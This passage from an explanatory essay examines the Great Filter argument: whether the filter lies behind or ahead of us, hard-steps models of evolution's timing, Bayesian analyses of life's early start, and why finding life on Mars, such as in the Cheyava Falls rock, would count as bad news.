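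Bostrom accepts that the filter could lie partly behind us and partly ahead. Even a small part ahead can be quite dangerous. If 21 of Hanson's 22 orders of magnitude are in the past and one is in the future, nine out of ten civilisations at our stage would still fail. A filter "mostly in the past" would therefore not be reason to relax, although all 22 orders of magnitude being in the past would also explain the silence.

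A civilisation could also fail to colonise space without dying out. *Two Types of Future Filters*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, claims only that a large future filter would leave us a slim chance of starting a visible, expanding civilisation. Bostrom can infer extinction because he has already dismissed the ideas that all civilisations stay at home and that all of them hide. Readers who give those ideas more weight should think extinction less likely, given the same filter. When Bostrom says "soon", he also assumes that interstellar travel is possible. He thinks we might be able to build self-copying probes within decades, centuries or millennia, so whatever stops us has to act before then.

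The remaining claim is that we have no reason to think ourselves luckier than other civilisations. The number $q$ is an average over all civilisations at our stage, and ours may be better or worse than average. A doctor who knows that a disease kills 99% of patients can revise the odds for a young, fit patient because the doctor has seen other patients. We know a great deal about our own politics and technology but nothing about any other civilisation's, so we can't tell which of our features are unusual.

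*The Great Filter isn't magic either* proposes a way to test for a late filter using only what we know about ourselves. If civilisations destroy themselves, something must cause it, and we can look for the cause. For nuclear war to be the filter, a civilisation like ours would need about a 99.999% chance of ending that way, so every year without nuclear war counts against the theory. Twenty bits of evidence would cancel odds of a million to one in favour of a late filter. That is equivalent to 20 independent observations, each half as likely if the theory is true as if it is false.

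The post concludes from this that anyone who fears a late filter should worry most about the risks we understand least. Suppose the best estimate of the overall risk from nuclear war is 10%, and one of two papers appears. Paper A shows that earlier estimates left out many important facts, and that including them lowers the risk to 5%. Paper B is a massive, well-tested model of international relations that puts the risk at 20%. Paper B gives us more reason to fear a nuclear war, but it makes nuclear war a less likely filter, because a risk that researchers have carefully measured at 20% won't turn out to be 99.999%. Paper A shows that researchers have missed important facts before, so they may be missing others. By the same reasoning, fear of a late filter should make us more worried about biotechnology but hardly more worried about asteroids.

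This works well against dangers that civilisations live with for a long time before they succumb, but much less well against a technology that nobody has invented yet. If a discovery due in 2100 destroys every civilisation that makes it, all of them will have had uneventful histories until then, so our own uneventful history can't show that we are different.

### Is it bad news?

*Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, a reply to Bostrom and Hanson, accepts that the filter may be ahead but denies that this should depress us. In its thought experiment, a powerful being called Omega will toss a coin and wipe out humanity if it lands heads, and you can choose to have the toss in one minute or in five years. Everyone should choose the later toss, because it gives humanity five more years even if it loses. Similarly, a universe with a late filter contains more life than one with an early filter,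 because more planets develop civilisations before they fail.

The example is convincing about which universe to choose, but we don't have that choice. A commenter on the post points out that we should prefer an early toss that has already come up tails to a late toss that could go either way. We have survived every filter so far, so learning that the biggest one is still to come would lower our estimate of our chances, even if a late filter is better for the universe as a whole. Bostrom's gloom about a future filter concerns our own prospects, so the example doesn't undermine it.

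### Does a warning help?

Hanson thought that the more of the filter remains, the more carefully humanity should try to avoid disasters. A large remaining filter would be bad news, but knowing about it might at least improve our chances.

In *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), Carl Shulman argues that the warning is worth very little. He starts from a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper used in decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

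Shulman argues that if nearly every civilisation fails, then nearly every common strategy must fail too. When we adopt a plan for getting past the filter, we learn that civilisations like ours adopt such plans, which is strong evidence that the plan won't work. Suppose a million civilisations have reached our stage, at most about one got through, and one in ten tried the plan. The plan can then have worked at most about once in 100,000 attempts, however promising it seems. If only one civilisation in a million tried it, the silence sets no useful limit on how well it works.

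Shulman concludes that we could trust a plan only if we were very confident that we were highly unusual in adopting it, perhaps because some bizarre fluke had made it possible. Awareness of the Great Filter doesn't make us unusual, since any species with telescopes and some probability theory could work it out.

*The Great Filter isn't magic either* replies that we may still be unusual, since knowing about an argument is different from acting on it. Few powerful people today take the Great Filter seriously. If we persuaded them to, and it had been very hard, we could conclude that few other civilisations had managed it, though the post admits that success would itself be some evidence that persuading them wasn't so hard. But even if only one civilisation in a thousand acts on the warning, a thousand of our imaginary million have done so and at most about one of them survived, so a plan has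 to be almost unique to escape Shulman's argument.

Shulman and Hanson disagree less than they seem to. Shulman allows that a strategy might improve our chances while leaving us almost certain to fail, as doubling a one-in-a-million chance would. The comparison with Death is also limited, because Death goes wherever he has predicted the man will go, whereas the filter doesn't depend on predictions about what we will do. Adopting a precaution may be evidence that it fails, but giving it up wouldn't make us any safer.

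A better reason not to be fatalistic is that the filter may be behind us. Suppose you are 90% confident that it is, and that our remaining risk of ruin in that case is 20%. In the other 10% of cases, a future filter leaves us a one in a million chance of survival. Consider a precaution that would cut the risk from 20% to 15% in the first case and double our chance of survival in the second. It would add 4.5 percentage points to our overall chance of survival through the first case, but only one in ten million through the second. Almost all the value of being careful comes from the worlds in which the filter is behind us, so thinking about the filter should hardly affect how careful we are.

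### Doing what nobody else has tried

Miller and Felton (2017) tried to draw practical advice from the problem that Shulman described. Turchin and Yampolskiy quote them at length in *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*. Miller and Felton argue that earlier civilisations probably tried the strategies that are cheap, have few side effects and look likely to work. The silence should therefore make us less confident in these strategies and more interested in ones that were unavailable or unattractive to others.

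Miller and Felton suggest using knowledge that earlier civilisations couldn't have had. Because the universe changes as it ages, astronomers today might be able to detect something that was undetectable a billion years ago. If so, we should put extra effort into finding out whether it can help us. They also suggest looking for planets that physics experiments have destroyed, which could help us learn what to avoid. Finally, they discuss getting past the dangerous period as fast as possible. If we launched a wave of self-copying probes, this would be evidence that the filter was already behind us. But that plan is obvious, so Shulman's argument fully applies to it.

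Turchin and Yampolskiy's most surprising suggestion is that the silence should make us slightly more willing to build a self-improving AI. A failed attempt might produce a machine that expands through the universe and destroys everything in its path. We don't see any such machines, which they say could mean that other civilisations have not explored this strategy much. That is a weak reason to try it, because others may have avoided it for good reasons, and we would also see no such machines if hardly any civilisation had got far enough to try.

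Turchin and Yampolskiy go further and propose choosing at random. In a version of the Damascus story, Death predicts the man's choice perfectly but can't predict a truly random coin toss, so tossing a coin gives the man an even chance of escaping. Humanity could use a random generator to decide which technologies to develop and which to abandon, in the hope of avoiding the one that kills everybody.

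They estimate that this would rarely work. If a random strategy saved one civilisation in ten and a hundred had tried it, about ten would have survived and there would be no silence to explain. If a hundred civilisations have failed before us, they recommend making about seven random yes-or-no choices, which would give us at best a 1% chance of surviving. They also note that if every civilisation gambled like this, the gambling itself might kill them, so they suggest first tossing another coin to decide whether to gamble at all.

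A 1% chance is better than none, but we have no reason to think our present chance is that low unless we are almost sure that the filter is ahead. Turchin and Yampolskiy accept that choosing technologies at random makes sense only if we can exclude other explanations of the silence. A civilisation that had already passed the filter would gain nothing by choosing this way.

### The black ball

Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013) describes an essay by the journalist Ross Andersen in which Bostrom still hoped that the Curiosity rover would find no sign of life on Mars. Six years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom returned to the idea of a technology that ruins whoever discovers it, but this time he introduced it without appealing to the lack of any sign of alien civilizations.

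Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We haven't drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to make a bomb. It turned out to take several kilograms of material that is very difficult to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any science student could eventually have destroyed a city, and no government could have kept the secret or confiscated all the glass.

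This is close to the technology that Bostrom described in 2008, which nearly every civilisation discovers and hardly any survives. In 2008 he started from the absence of other civilisations and asked what could have stopped them. His 2019 argument starts from the weaknesses of human society, so someone who rejects the Great Filter argument can still accept it. He argued that states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing terrible things, that the world has no dependable way to solve its shared problems, and that among billions of people there will always be a few who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

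The 2019 hypothesis is also much weaker than a filter. Bostrom counts a civilisation as devastated if a disaster kills at least 15% of the world's population, or cuts economic output by more than half for over a decade. A species could recover from either within a few centuries, a negligible delay by his own earlier standard. He mentions a stricter version in which the disaster is existential, but even that makes an exception for civilisations with good enough policing and global government, and he stresses that a vulnerable world isn't necessarily doomed. For black balls to explain the silence, almost every civilisation would have to draw one before building such institutions, or the institutions would have to be useless.

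Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest that one type of black ball might meet that condition, namely a technology whose danger is hidden. Ordinary, responsible people would set off the disaster without malice or conflict. Their example, which comes from Bostrom, is a particle accelerator that creates a strange form of matter, which then converts the whole planet into more of itself. Better policing wouldn't help, because nobody would know about the danger. The example is a poor candidate, though, because cosmic rays already collide in nature at far higher energies than accelerators can reach, as Bostrom pointed out in 2002.

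## What the timing of evolution says about past obstacles

If past evolutionary steps were hard enough to explain the silence on their own, we would have much less reason to fear a future filter. We can't rerun the history of life to see how often it gets this far, but we know roughly when the major steps happened. The physicist Brandon Carter realised that these dates give some evidence of how likely the steps were.

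Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, started from a coincidence. The Sun will burn hydrogen for about ten billion years, and we appeared roughly halfway through. Nuclear physics determines how long a star burns, while evolution depends on mutation and selection, so it is odd that the two should take similar lengths of time. Carter considered three possibilities for how long intelligent life usually takes to evolve on a planet like ours:

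- much less than the star's lifetime, in which case we should have appeared when the Sun was young
- about the same, which would leave the coincidence unexplained
- much longer, in which case nearly every planet runs out of time, and the rare successes tend to come late

Carter chose the third and concluded that our history included at least one step that was very improbable in the time available, and probably no more than two. Such a step is usually called a hard step, meaning that its expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable.

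### Five locks in one hour

Hanson uses locks to show what a series of hard steps looks like afterwards. You have one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The first has one dial with ten numbers, the second has two dials, and so on up to five. You will succeed only about once in 10,000 attempts. Hanson worked out how long each lock takes on average in those rare successes:

| Lock | Usual time (hours) | Time when all five open within the hour |
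|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The easy locks take about their usual time. The five-dial lock takes no longer than the four-dial lock, even though it is ten times as hard.

This happens because a hard lock is about as likely to open in the first minute of the hour as in the last. If a lock opens at a constant rate $f$, the probability density of a wait of length $t$ is $f e^{-ft}$, which is almost exactly $f$ when $ft$ is small. For $n$ hard locks the joint density is therefore about $f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n$, whatever the individual waits are. Every way of dividing up the hour is equally likely, so each hard lock gets the same share on average, and so does the time left over. With a window of length $W$,

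$$P(\text{success}) \approx \frac{f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n\, W^n}{n!}, \qquad \text{average time per hard step} = \text{average time left} = \frac{W}{n+1}$$

The difficulty of the locks affects only the first formula. Replacing the five-dial lock with a ten-dial one would make success 100,000 times rarer but would hardly change the times in the successful cases. Someone who saw only those times could estimate how many hard locks there were, but not how hard they were.

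The result holds even if evolution doesn't follow one fixed sequence. *New Hard Steps Results*, on Overcoming Bias, describes how the statistician David Aldous extended it to branching paths, in which several processes compete at each stage and the winner determines where the path goes next. Aldous also warned against relying too much on simple models.

### How many hard steps?

The second formula can be used to estimate the number of hard steps on Earth. If half the habitable time is left, the best guess is one step, which is why Carter first settled on one or two. Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun will make the Earth too hot for complex life in about a billion years. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) therefore took the habitable time to be about six billion years, five-sixths of which has passed. Carter now favoured five hard steps, or six if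 life began on Mars and travelled here, and thought anything from four to eight was reasonable. A more recent estimate gives complex life another 1.8 billion years, which would lower the number to two or three.

The time left is a single observation, so it can't establish how many hard steps there were. Suppose one-sixth of the window remains. With only one hard step, one in six successful planets would have no more time than that left. With twelve, one in nine would still have at least that much.

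Hanson also used the gaps between major changes in the fossil record. Simple cells appeared within 0.9 billion years of the Earth's cooling, and perhaps within 0.5. Large complex cells came 2 billion years later, and evolution suddenly sped up 0.8 billion years after that, possibly because of sex. Multicellular life appeared after another 0.5 billion years, and humans after a further 0.6. The model also predicts uneven gaps, because the time for each hard step varies by at least three-quarters of its average.

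Hanson then adjusted the list. Complex cells spread around the time oxygen built up in the air, so their appearance may mark a change in the environment rather than the moment of a hard step. Brains have grown fairly steadily in both mammals and birds since the dinosaurs died out. If big brains needed a hard step, it probably came before those two lines separated about 0.3 billion years ago, soon after eggs that could survive on land evolved. He ended up with seven to nine hard steps, typically 0.3 billion years apart.

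This version also predicted about 0.3 billion years of remaining habitable time. Current estimates are three to six times as long. If the average were 0.3 billion years, the chance of at least 0.9 billion years remaining would be only about one in twenty, so the higher counts of hard steps look doubtful. Hanson allows for three to nine steps in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on Overcoming Bias.

### Which steps were they?

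The following candidates come up most often:

- the origin of life, at least 3.5 billion years ago and perhaps more than 4 billion
- complex cells with a nucleus, called eukaryotes, by about 1.8 billion years ago
- sexual reproduction, by 1.2 billion years ago
- animals with many cells, about 0.6 billion years ago
- language and human intelligence, very recently

Bostrom suggests that a good candidate for the Great Filter should have happened only once and should have taken a long time to occur even after everything it needed was in place. Flight, eyes and limbs fail the first test because they evolved several times. The change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* was quick by geological standards, so it does poorly on the second.

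The evolution of complex cells is a good candidate for a past obstacle. As far as we know, it happened only once, and Bostrom estimates that it came about 1.8 billion years after the first simple cells. One simple cell had to take in another, which became the part that now supplies the cell's energy. Biologists still don't know how this happened, because the machinery that lets a cell swallow things exists only in complex cells.

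Bostrom also lists multicellular life, but it is a weaker candidate because it seems to have evolved more than 40 times, according to *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021). Animals may still be special because their cells, unlike those of plants and fungi, can swallow other cells. Sex may have begun together with complex cells, in which case the two shouldn't count as separate steps.

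The lock example shows a limit of Bostrom's second test. A long delay suggests that a step wasn't easy, but a longer delay doesn't mean that one hard step was harder than another. Complex cells took longer to appear than life did, yet the origin of life could still be any number of times less probable.

### Does an early start mean that life is easy?

Life appeared within a few hundred million years of the first oceans, which many people have taken as evidence that it arises easily. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, argued that this does not follow. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, planets where life started late become uninhabitable before intelligence can appear. All observers would then find that life on their planet started fairly early, even if life almost never starts.

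The astronomer David Kipping calculated how much evidence remains after allowing for this. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, compared the hypothesis that life usually starts quickly on a planet like ours with the hypothesis that it usually takes longer than the planet stays habitable. The case least favourable to a quick start is one in which intelligence evolves very slowly, since observers then need life to begin early. Even then, the likelihood ratio in favour of a quick start is at least

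$$\frac{T}{2\,t_L}$$

where $T$ is the habitable span, about 5.3 billion years, and $t_L$ is the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life. Undisputed microfossils from Australia are 3.465 billion years old, which gives a ratio of 2.8. Disputed traces of carbon in a 4.1-billion-year-old crystal raise it to 8.7. Kipping also found odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare even where life exists, which is barely evidence at all.

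A genetic study has since dated the last common ancestor of all living things to about 4.2 billion years ago. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) put this date into the formula and got 13, above the threshold of 10 that statisticians often use for "strong evidence". (Abiogenesis is the origin of life from nonliving matter.) He notes that the new date may be wrong, and that even if life starts quickly in Earth-like conditions, such conditions may be rare.

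The figure of 13 means that if the origin of life were the first of two hard steps, about one successful planet in 13 would get life as early as the Earth did. But Kipping treats everything after the origin of life as one process. If there were five hard steps in all, the first would tend to come sooner, and the figure would fall to between five and six. The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A factor of 13 would shorten odds of 1,000 to 1 against an easy origin only to about 77 to 1 against.

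Life's early start on Earth is modest evidence against a hard origin, but it is no stronger against an extremely hard one. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compared several earlier calculations and found that they differ mainly in which facts they treat as already known. In all of them, as the assumed rate of life's origin falls, the probability of the early date levels off at a value above zero. An average wait of a trillion years for life to start on a planet therefore fits the early date as well as a wait of a trillion trillion years, provided there are enough planets for observers to arise somewhere.

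Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that a much earlier date for the first life, within five million years of the Earth becoming habitable, would be enough to conclude that the origin of life isn't extremely rare. For that date, Kipping's formula would give a ratio of about 500.

### Estimating the odds from the dates

Carter assumed that some steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose the steps in advance and used the dates to estimate how long each would take on average. Their fullest model has four steps: life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. Their prior for each average time gave equal weight to every order of magnitude, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10<sup>19</sup> years. They then updated on the dates, correcting for the fact that we could only observe a history in which all four steps happened in time.

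The table gives their probabilities that the chance of completing all four steps while the Earth is habitable is better than various thresholds.

| Chance of completing all four steps | Probability before using the dates | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Better than 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> | 39% | 1.4% |
| Better than 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> | 71% | 11% |

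On these assumptions, there is an 89% probability that the four steps amount to at least 24 orders of magnitude. That is more than Hanson's whole filter, so no future obstacle would be needed to explain the silence.

The top row is much more reliable than the bottom one. The dates are strong evidence against short waiting times, because steps that usually took ten million years would not have taken a billion. They are little help in telling long waits from extremely long ones, so that part of the result depends on the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that their upper limit of 10<sup>19</sup> years is arbitrary. But the prior would have to exclude average waits over about ten billion years to give even odds that the chance is better than 1 in 100, and they see no good reason to exclude them. For example, a step that needed 100 yes-or-no features to come together by luck would succeed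 only once in about 10<sup>30</sup> tries.

Their conclusion also depends on how we should reason from our own existence. The Self-Indication Assumption, which favours hypotheses that imply more observers like us, would largely reverse it.

The model makes a testable prediction about planets around red dwarfs. The chance of completing $n$ hard steps grows as the $n$th power of the time available, and a typical red dwarf shines for about a trillion years. If these planets were as suitable for life as the Earth, nearly all observers should eventually live on them. Because we orbit a yellow star, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something makes planets around red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable. If astronomers find otherwise, that would be evidence against the model.

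### Waiting for oxygen

This reasoning assumes that each step could have happened on Earth at any time once the previous one was complete. Mills, Macalady and colleagues dispute that assumption in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that each development had to wait until the environment allowed it and then happened fairly quickly.

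Oxygen is the main example. The air had almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and complex cells probably needed at least a little. People need more than half the present level, and oxygen has stayed above that threshold for only about the last 400 million years. The Earth has therefore been fit for humans for only the last 9% of its history, so we can explain our late arrival without assuming that our evolution was improbable.

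Mills and colleagues also question whether the candidate steps happened only once. Other lineages may have made the same step and died out. A small group of amoebas acquired photosynthetic structures around 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants, and only three species are known. If they had lived a billion years ago and vanished, palaeontologists would probably not know about them. The first lineage to make a step may also block others by taking all the available space or by changing the environment. Life did this when it filled the air with oxygen, which would destroy the chemistry that probably gave rise to the first organisms.

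These points seriously weaken Bostrom's first test, since a step that happened only once may still have been easy. They don't show that any particular step was easy, and Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Oxygen can't explain when the first cells or the first oxygen-producing microbes appeared, so Mills and colleagues look to other conditions for those steps, such as the temperature of the early oceans.

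Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested part of the oxygen explanation. In one version of their model, land vertebrates couldn't evolve until oxygen rose, and intelligence couldn't evolve until there were land vertebrates. This made faster rates more plausible, but there was still a more than 60% probability that intelligence had less than a 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> chance of evolving.

In a reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that any one step might have had to wait for its environment, but asks why the steps should then be roughly evenly spaced, with gaps about as long as the time the Earth has left. The five steps that Mills and colleagues list have gaps averaging 0.84 billion years, close to the usual estimates of the remaining time. But a handful of uncertain dates is weak evidence for a pattern. Oxygen levels may also depend on the cooling of the Earth's interior, which takes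 billions of years, so Carter's coincidence may be less surprising than he thought.

If oxygen rarely builds up in time, the obstacle is geological instead of biological, but it still belongs to the past filter. Mills and colleagues think timely oxygen buildup may well be common, in which case they expect detectable technology to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Hanson's other objection is that, because we see no sign of other civilizations, an enormous filter would then have to lie between our present stage and visible expansion, unless such expansion is impossible.

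## Why life on Mars would count as bad news

The dates of evolutionary steps on Earth leave much room for disagreement about the past filter. A second example of life would resolve more of it, but Bostrom hopes that nobody finds one. "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit", he wrote in 2008. He thought traces of bacteria or algae on Mars would be bad news, and a fossil trilobite or small mammal very bad news. Hanson had already warned that evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, though valuable.

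### The inference in numbers

Bostrom reasons that if life began independently on both Mars and Earth, it must have begun millions of times across the galaxy. The origin of life then couldn't be the very improbable step that explains why we see no signs of other civilizations. Finding such life would rule out one possible filter in our past without ruling out any in our future, so the filter would be more likely to lie ahead.

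The more complex the life found on Mars, the more candidates for the filter it would remove from our past. Finding microbes would leave the evolution of complex cells and every later step as possible obstacles. Finding a multicellular organism would eliminate most of those, and finding a vertebrate would leave little except intelligence. Bostrom told his radio audience in 2007 that if a vertebrate were found, the probability that most of the filter is ahead of us would be "overwhelming".

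Unlike life on Earth, life on Mars would be evidence of how easily life begins, because we could have existed whether or not anything ever lived there.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that after accounting for the silence you assign a 50% probability to a filter at the origin of life, 30% to one later in our past and 20% to one ahead of us.

| Where the filter is | Before any discovery | After independent microbes | After a vertebrate fossil |
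|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Later in our past | 30% | 60% | 13% |
| Ahead of us | 20% | 40% | 87% |

Finding microbes rules out the first row. The other two rows keep their ratio of 3 to 2, so they rise to 60% and 40%. The last column is based on the assumption that finding a vertebrate would also rule out nine-tenths of the possibilities in the second row. That cuts the original 30% to 3%, and a ratio of 3 to 20 gives 13% and 87%.

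The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Someone who began with 49%, 49% and 2% would put only 4% on a filter ahead after finding microbes, and 29% after finding the vertebrate. That fifteenfold increase should alarm them, but they would still think the filter was probably behind us.

A sterile Mars would be only slightly good news, because life might not have begun there even if it begins easily. Suppose life had a 10% chance of beginning on Mars if the origin of life isn't the filter, and almost no chance if it is. Finding Mars sterile would then lower the 20% in the table to 19%, while finding microbes that arose independently would raise it to 40%.

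### Could Martians be our relatives?

Meteorite impacts have thrown pieces of Mars into space, and some have landed on Earth. Living microbes might have made the same journey when both planets were young. Mars probably cooled first, so our ancestors may have come from there. If life began once and spread to the neighbouring planet, finding it on both would not be evidence of how often life begins.

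Suppose scientists find Martian microbes but can't tell whether they are related to life on Earth. If the origin of life is the filter, Martian life would have to share an origin with ours. Say this makes the discovery a fifth as likely as it would be if life began easily. The probability of a filter ahead then rises from 20% to 33%, rather than 40%. If rocks carried microbes between the planets so easily that Mars would have had life in either case, the probability stays at 20%.

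Biologists could probably recognise a separate origin in living microbes, for example if the microbes used a different genetic system. It would be much harder with fossils more than three billion years old, because their original molecules may not have survived.

Even if life on Mars and Earth shared an origin, a Martian discovery could still be bad news if it showed that a later step had happened independently on both planets. For example, if related microbes had separately evolved into complex cells on each planet, that step would no longer be a good candidate for the filter.

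Earth and Mars also share a star and formed from the same cloud of gas and dust. The first step on Hanson's list is the right sort of star system, and if ours is extraordinarily favourable to life, life could have begun twice here and almost nowhere else. Bostrom's claim that life would have arisen "millions of times across the galaxy" therefore depends on our solar system being fairly ordinary. Life around another star would be better evidence on both counts.

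### One big obstacle or several

The table assumes that a single step accounts for nearly the whole filter. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) argues that life elsewhere is worse news the closer it is to our own stage of development, whether there is one hard step or several. The direction is right, but the size of the effect can differ greatly between the two cases.

In Hanson's version, eleven steps contribute two orders of magnitude each to the filter, and one of them is still ahead of us. If we found independent microbes and concluded that the origin of life is easy, the other ten steps would have to make up its two orders. Spread evenly, that adds 0.2 orders to each step, and our chance of passing the last one falls from one in 100 to about one in 160, which is bad news but not devastating. A vertebrate fossil would still be terrible, because it would leave very few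 steps to share the missing orders.

### Does the conclusion depend on the prior?

Vilhelm Verendel and Olle Häggström tested the inference more formally in *Fermi's paradox, Extraterrestrial Life and the Future of Humanity*. They divided the chance $p$ that a suitable planet produces a civilisation like ours into two parts. The first, $r$, is the chance that the planet gets as far as amoebas, and the second, $s$, is the chance that it then gets as far as us. With $q$ still standing for the chance that a civilisation at our stage becomes visible across the universe, the silence implies that

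$$N \times r \times s \times q \lesssim 1$$

They treated the silence as $N$ planets that had all failed to produce a visible civilisation, and a discovery of primitive life as one planet that had passed the first step. They then calculated how the discovery changes the expected value of $q$. This requires a prior, meaning a distribution that describes what we believe about $r$, $s$ and $q$ before seeing any of this evidence. They tried three:

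- a uniform prior, under which each number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others
- a log-uniform prior, which gives equal weight to every order of magnitude down to 10<sup>-100</sup>, again independently
- a log-uniform prior that forces all three numbers to be equal

Verendel and Häggström introduced the second prior because the uniform prior almost excludes very small values of $r$. If life needs a long RNA molecule to assemble by chance, $r$ could easily be below 10<sup>-50</sup>, but the uniform prior gives that possibility a probability of only 10<sup>-50</sup>. The third prior represents the idea that some universes readily produce complexity of every kind, while others produce none at any level.

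With 10<sup>22</sup> planets, the expected value of $q$ works out roughly as follows.

| Prior | Silence only | Silence and primitive life on one planet | Silence and a civilisation like ours on one planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, independent | 4% | 2% | 1 in 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Log-uniform, independent | 0.42% | 0.35% | 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Log-uniform, all equal | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 30 million |

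The first two priors support Bostrom. Under the uniform prior, the silence leaves about 22 orders of magnitude to divide among the three steps, and every division is about equally likely, so $q$ gets a third of them on average. Finding primitive life would show that $r$ isn't tiny and raise $q$'s average share to half. Finding a civilisation like ours would leave almost the whole filter to $q$.

Under the second prior, finding primitive life on Mars reduces our chances by only about a fifth. This prior allows $s$ to be as small as 10<sup>-100</sup>, so the improbability of evolving from amoebas to people can usually explain the silence by itself.

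The third prior reverses the conclusion. If all three numbers are equal, finding that $r$ is larger than we thought means that $q$ is larger too, and our chances improve about a hundredfold, but only from one in 5 billion to one in 40 million. If there are three equal steps and we see no other civilizations, each step, including the one ahead of us, must reduce the odds by more than seven orders of magnitude. Anyone who held this prior would already believe that we were almost certain to fail, and finding life on Mars would give them little reason for optimism.

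Verendel and Häggström think the third prior is too extreme. They prove that the reversal still holds if they mix in a little of the uniform prior, so that no combination of values is impossible. They conclude that Bostrom's intuition has some appeal but needs an assumption about the prior, and that any result should be highly tentative because we have too little data to outweigh the choice of prior. Like Bostrom, they leave our own evolution out of the data, though they note that philosophers disagree about doing so.

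The discovery would be good news only if life starting easily made civilisations more likely to succeed. It is hard to see why it would, since the chemistry that produces the first cell has little to do with whether a species can control its weapons. A link between $r$ and $s$ is more plausible, because both depend on biology, but it would make the discovery worse. Martian microbes would then suggest that all the biological steps are easy, so more of the filter would have to lie ahead.

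### Would advanced aliens be better news?

Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, argues that finding a civilisation above our level would be bad news too, unless it were big enough to see from far away. Suppose some UFOs turned out to be alien probes. At least one species would have survived the dangers that we face now, which would show that its level is easier to reach than we thought. But the universe would still contain no civilisation that big. The total filter would be as large as before, and more of it would have to lie between us and that final stage. Hanson adds that aliens who had come here without remaking the galaxy would probably intend to stop us from doing so.

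Hanson also thinks that looking further into space and finding nothing would be bad news, because it would imply a larger total filter. The only good news he can imagine astronomers finding is a vast civilisation that we have somehow overlooked.

His conclusion is about our chances of becoming vast, and someone who cares mainly about survival could reasonably feel differently. A civilisation that had sent probes between the stars and lived quietly for a million years would count as a failure under Hanson's definition, but it would still show that technology needn't kill its inventors. The distinction between becoming vast and surviving matters less for microbes, because finding them would give us no evidence about whether civilisations that stay small survive.

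### The spotted rock

The best current candidate for past life on Mars is in a rock called Cheyava Falls, which NASA's Perseverance rover sampled in July 2024 in an ancient river valley at the edge of Jezero Crater. *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature*) describes the rock as a reddish mudstone that contains organic carbon. It has pale spots up to a millimetre across, which the team nicknamed leopard spots. Their dark rims are rich in iron phosphate and their centres in iron sulphide.

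On Earth, microbes can produce both minerals by using iron and sulphate to consume organic matter, much as we use oxygen. Hurowitz and colleagues first tried to explain the spots without life. The iron phosphate is fairly easy to explain, because many organic compounds can drive the necessary reaction at 10 to 80°C. The sulphide is harder to explain because, without microbes, organic matter turns sulphate into sulphide extremely slowly below about 150 to 200°C, and the rock shows no clear sign of such heating. Volcanic gas could have supplied the sulphide from elsewhere, but the rover had found no evidence of a suitable source in the areas it had explored.

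They call the spots a "potential biosignature", meaning that life could have made them but more evidence is needed to decide. A 2026 study found that the carbon forms a complex network of atoms, which can arise with or without life. Kyle Uckert, one of the study's leaders, says in Geo.tv's *Nasa rover takes a closer look at organic carbon on Mars* (2026) that the result doesn't "push the needle" in either direction, which in Bayes' rule means a likelihood ratio of about 1.

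The spots themselves should probably raise our estimate of the risk ahead slightly. In the earlier example, independent life had a 5% chance of having existed on Mars. If spots like these are three times as likely with life as without it, that chance rises to 14%, and the probability of a filter ahead rises from 20% to 22%. The factor of three is a guess, and the possibility of a shared origin would make the change even smaller.

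Hurowitz and colleagues think laboratories on Earth would have the best chance of settling the matter. However, Brown (2026) reports in *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled* that in January 2026 the US Congress ended the existing programme to return the sample, and that no approved mission has replaced it. Exame's *Nasa encontra possível pista de vida em Marte* (2026) gives estimates of up to 11 billion dollars for the old plan, with the samples arriving only around 2040. In mid-November, The Planetary Society expected Congress to leave NASA's 2027 budget to its newly elected members, who take over in January (*The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026*, 2026).

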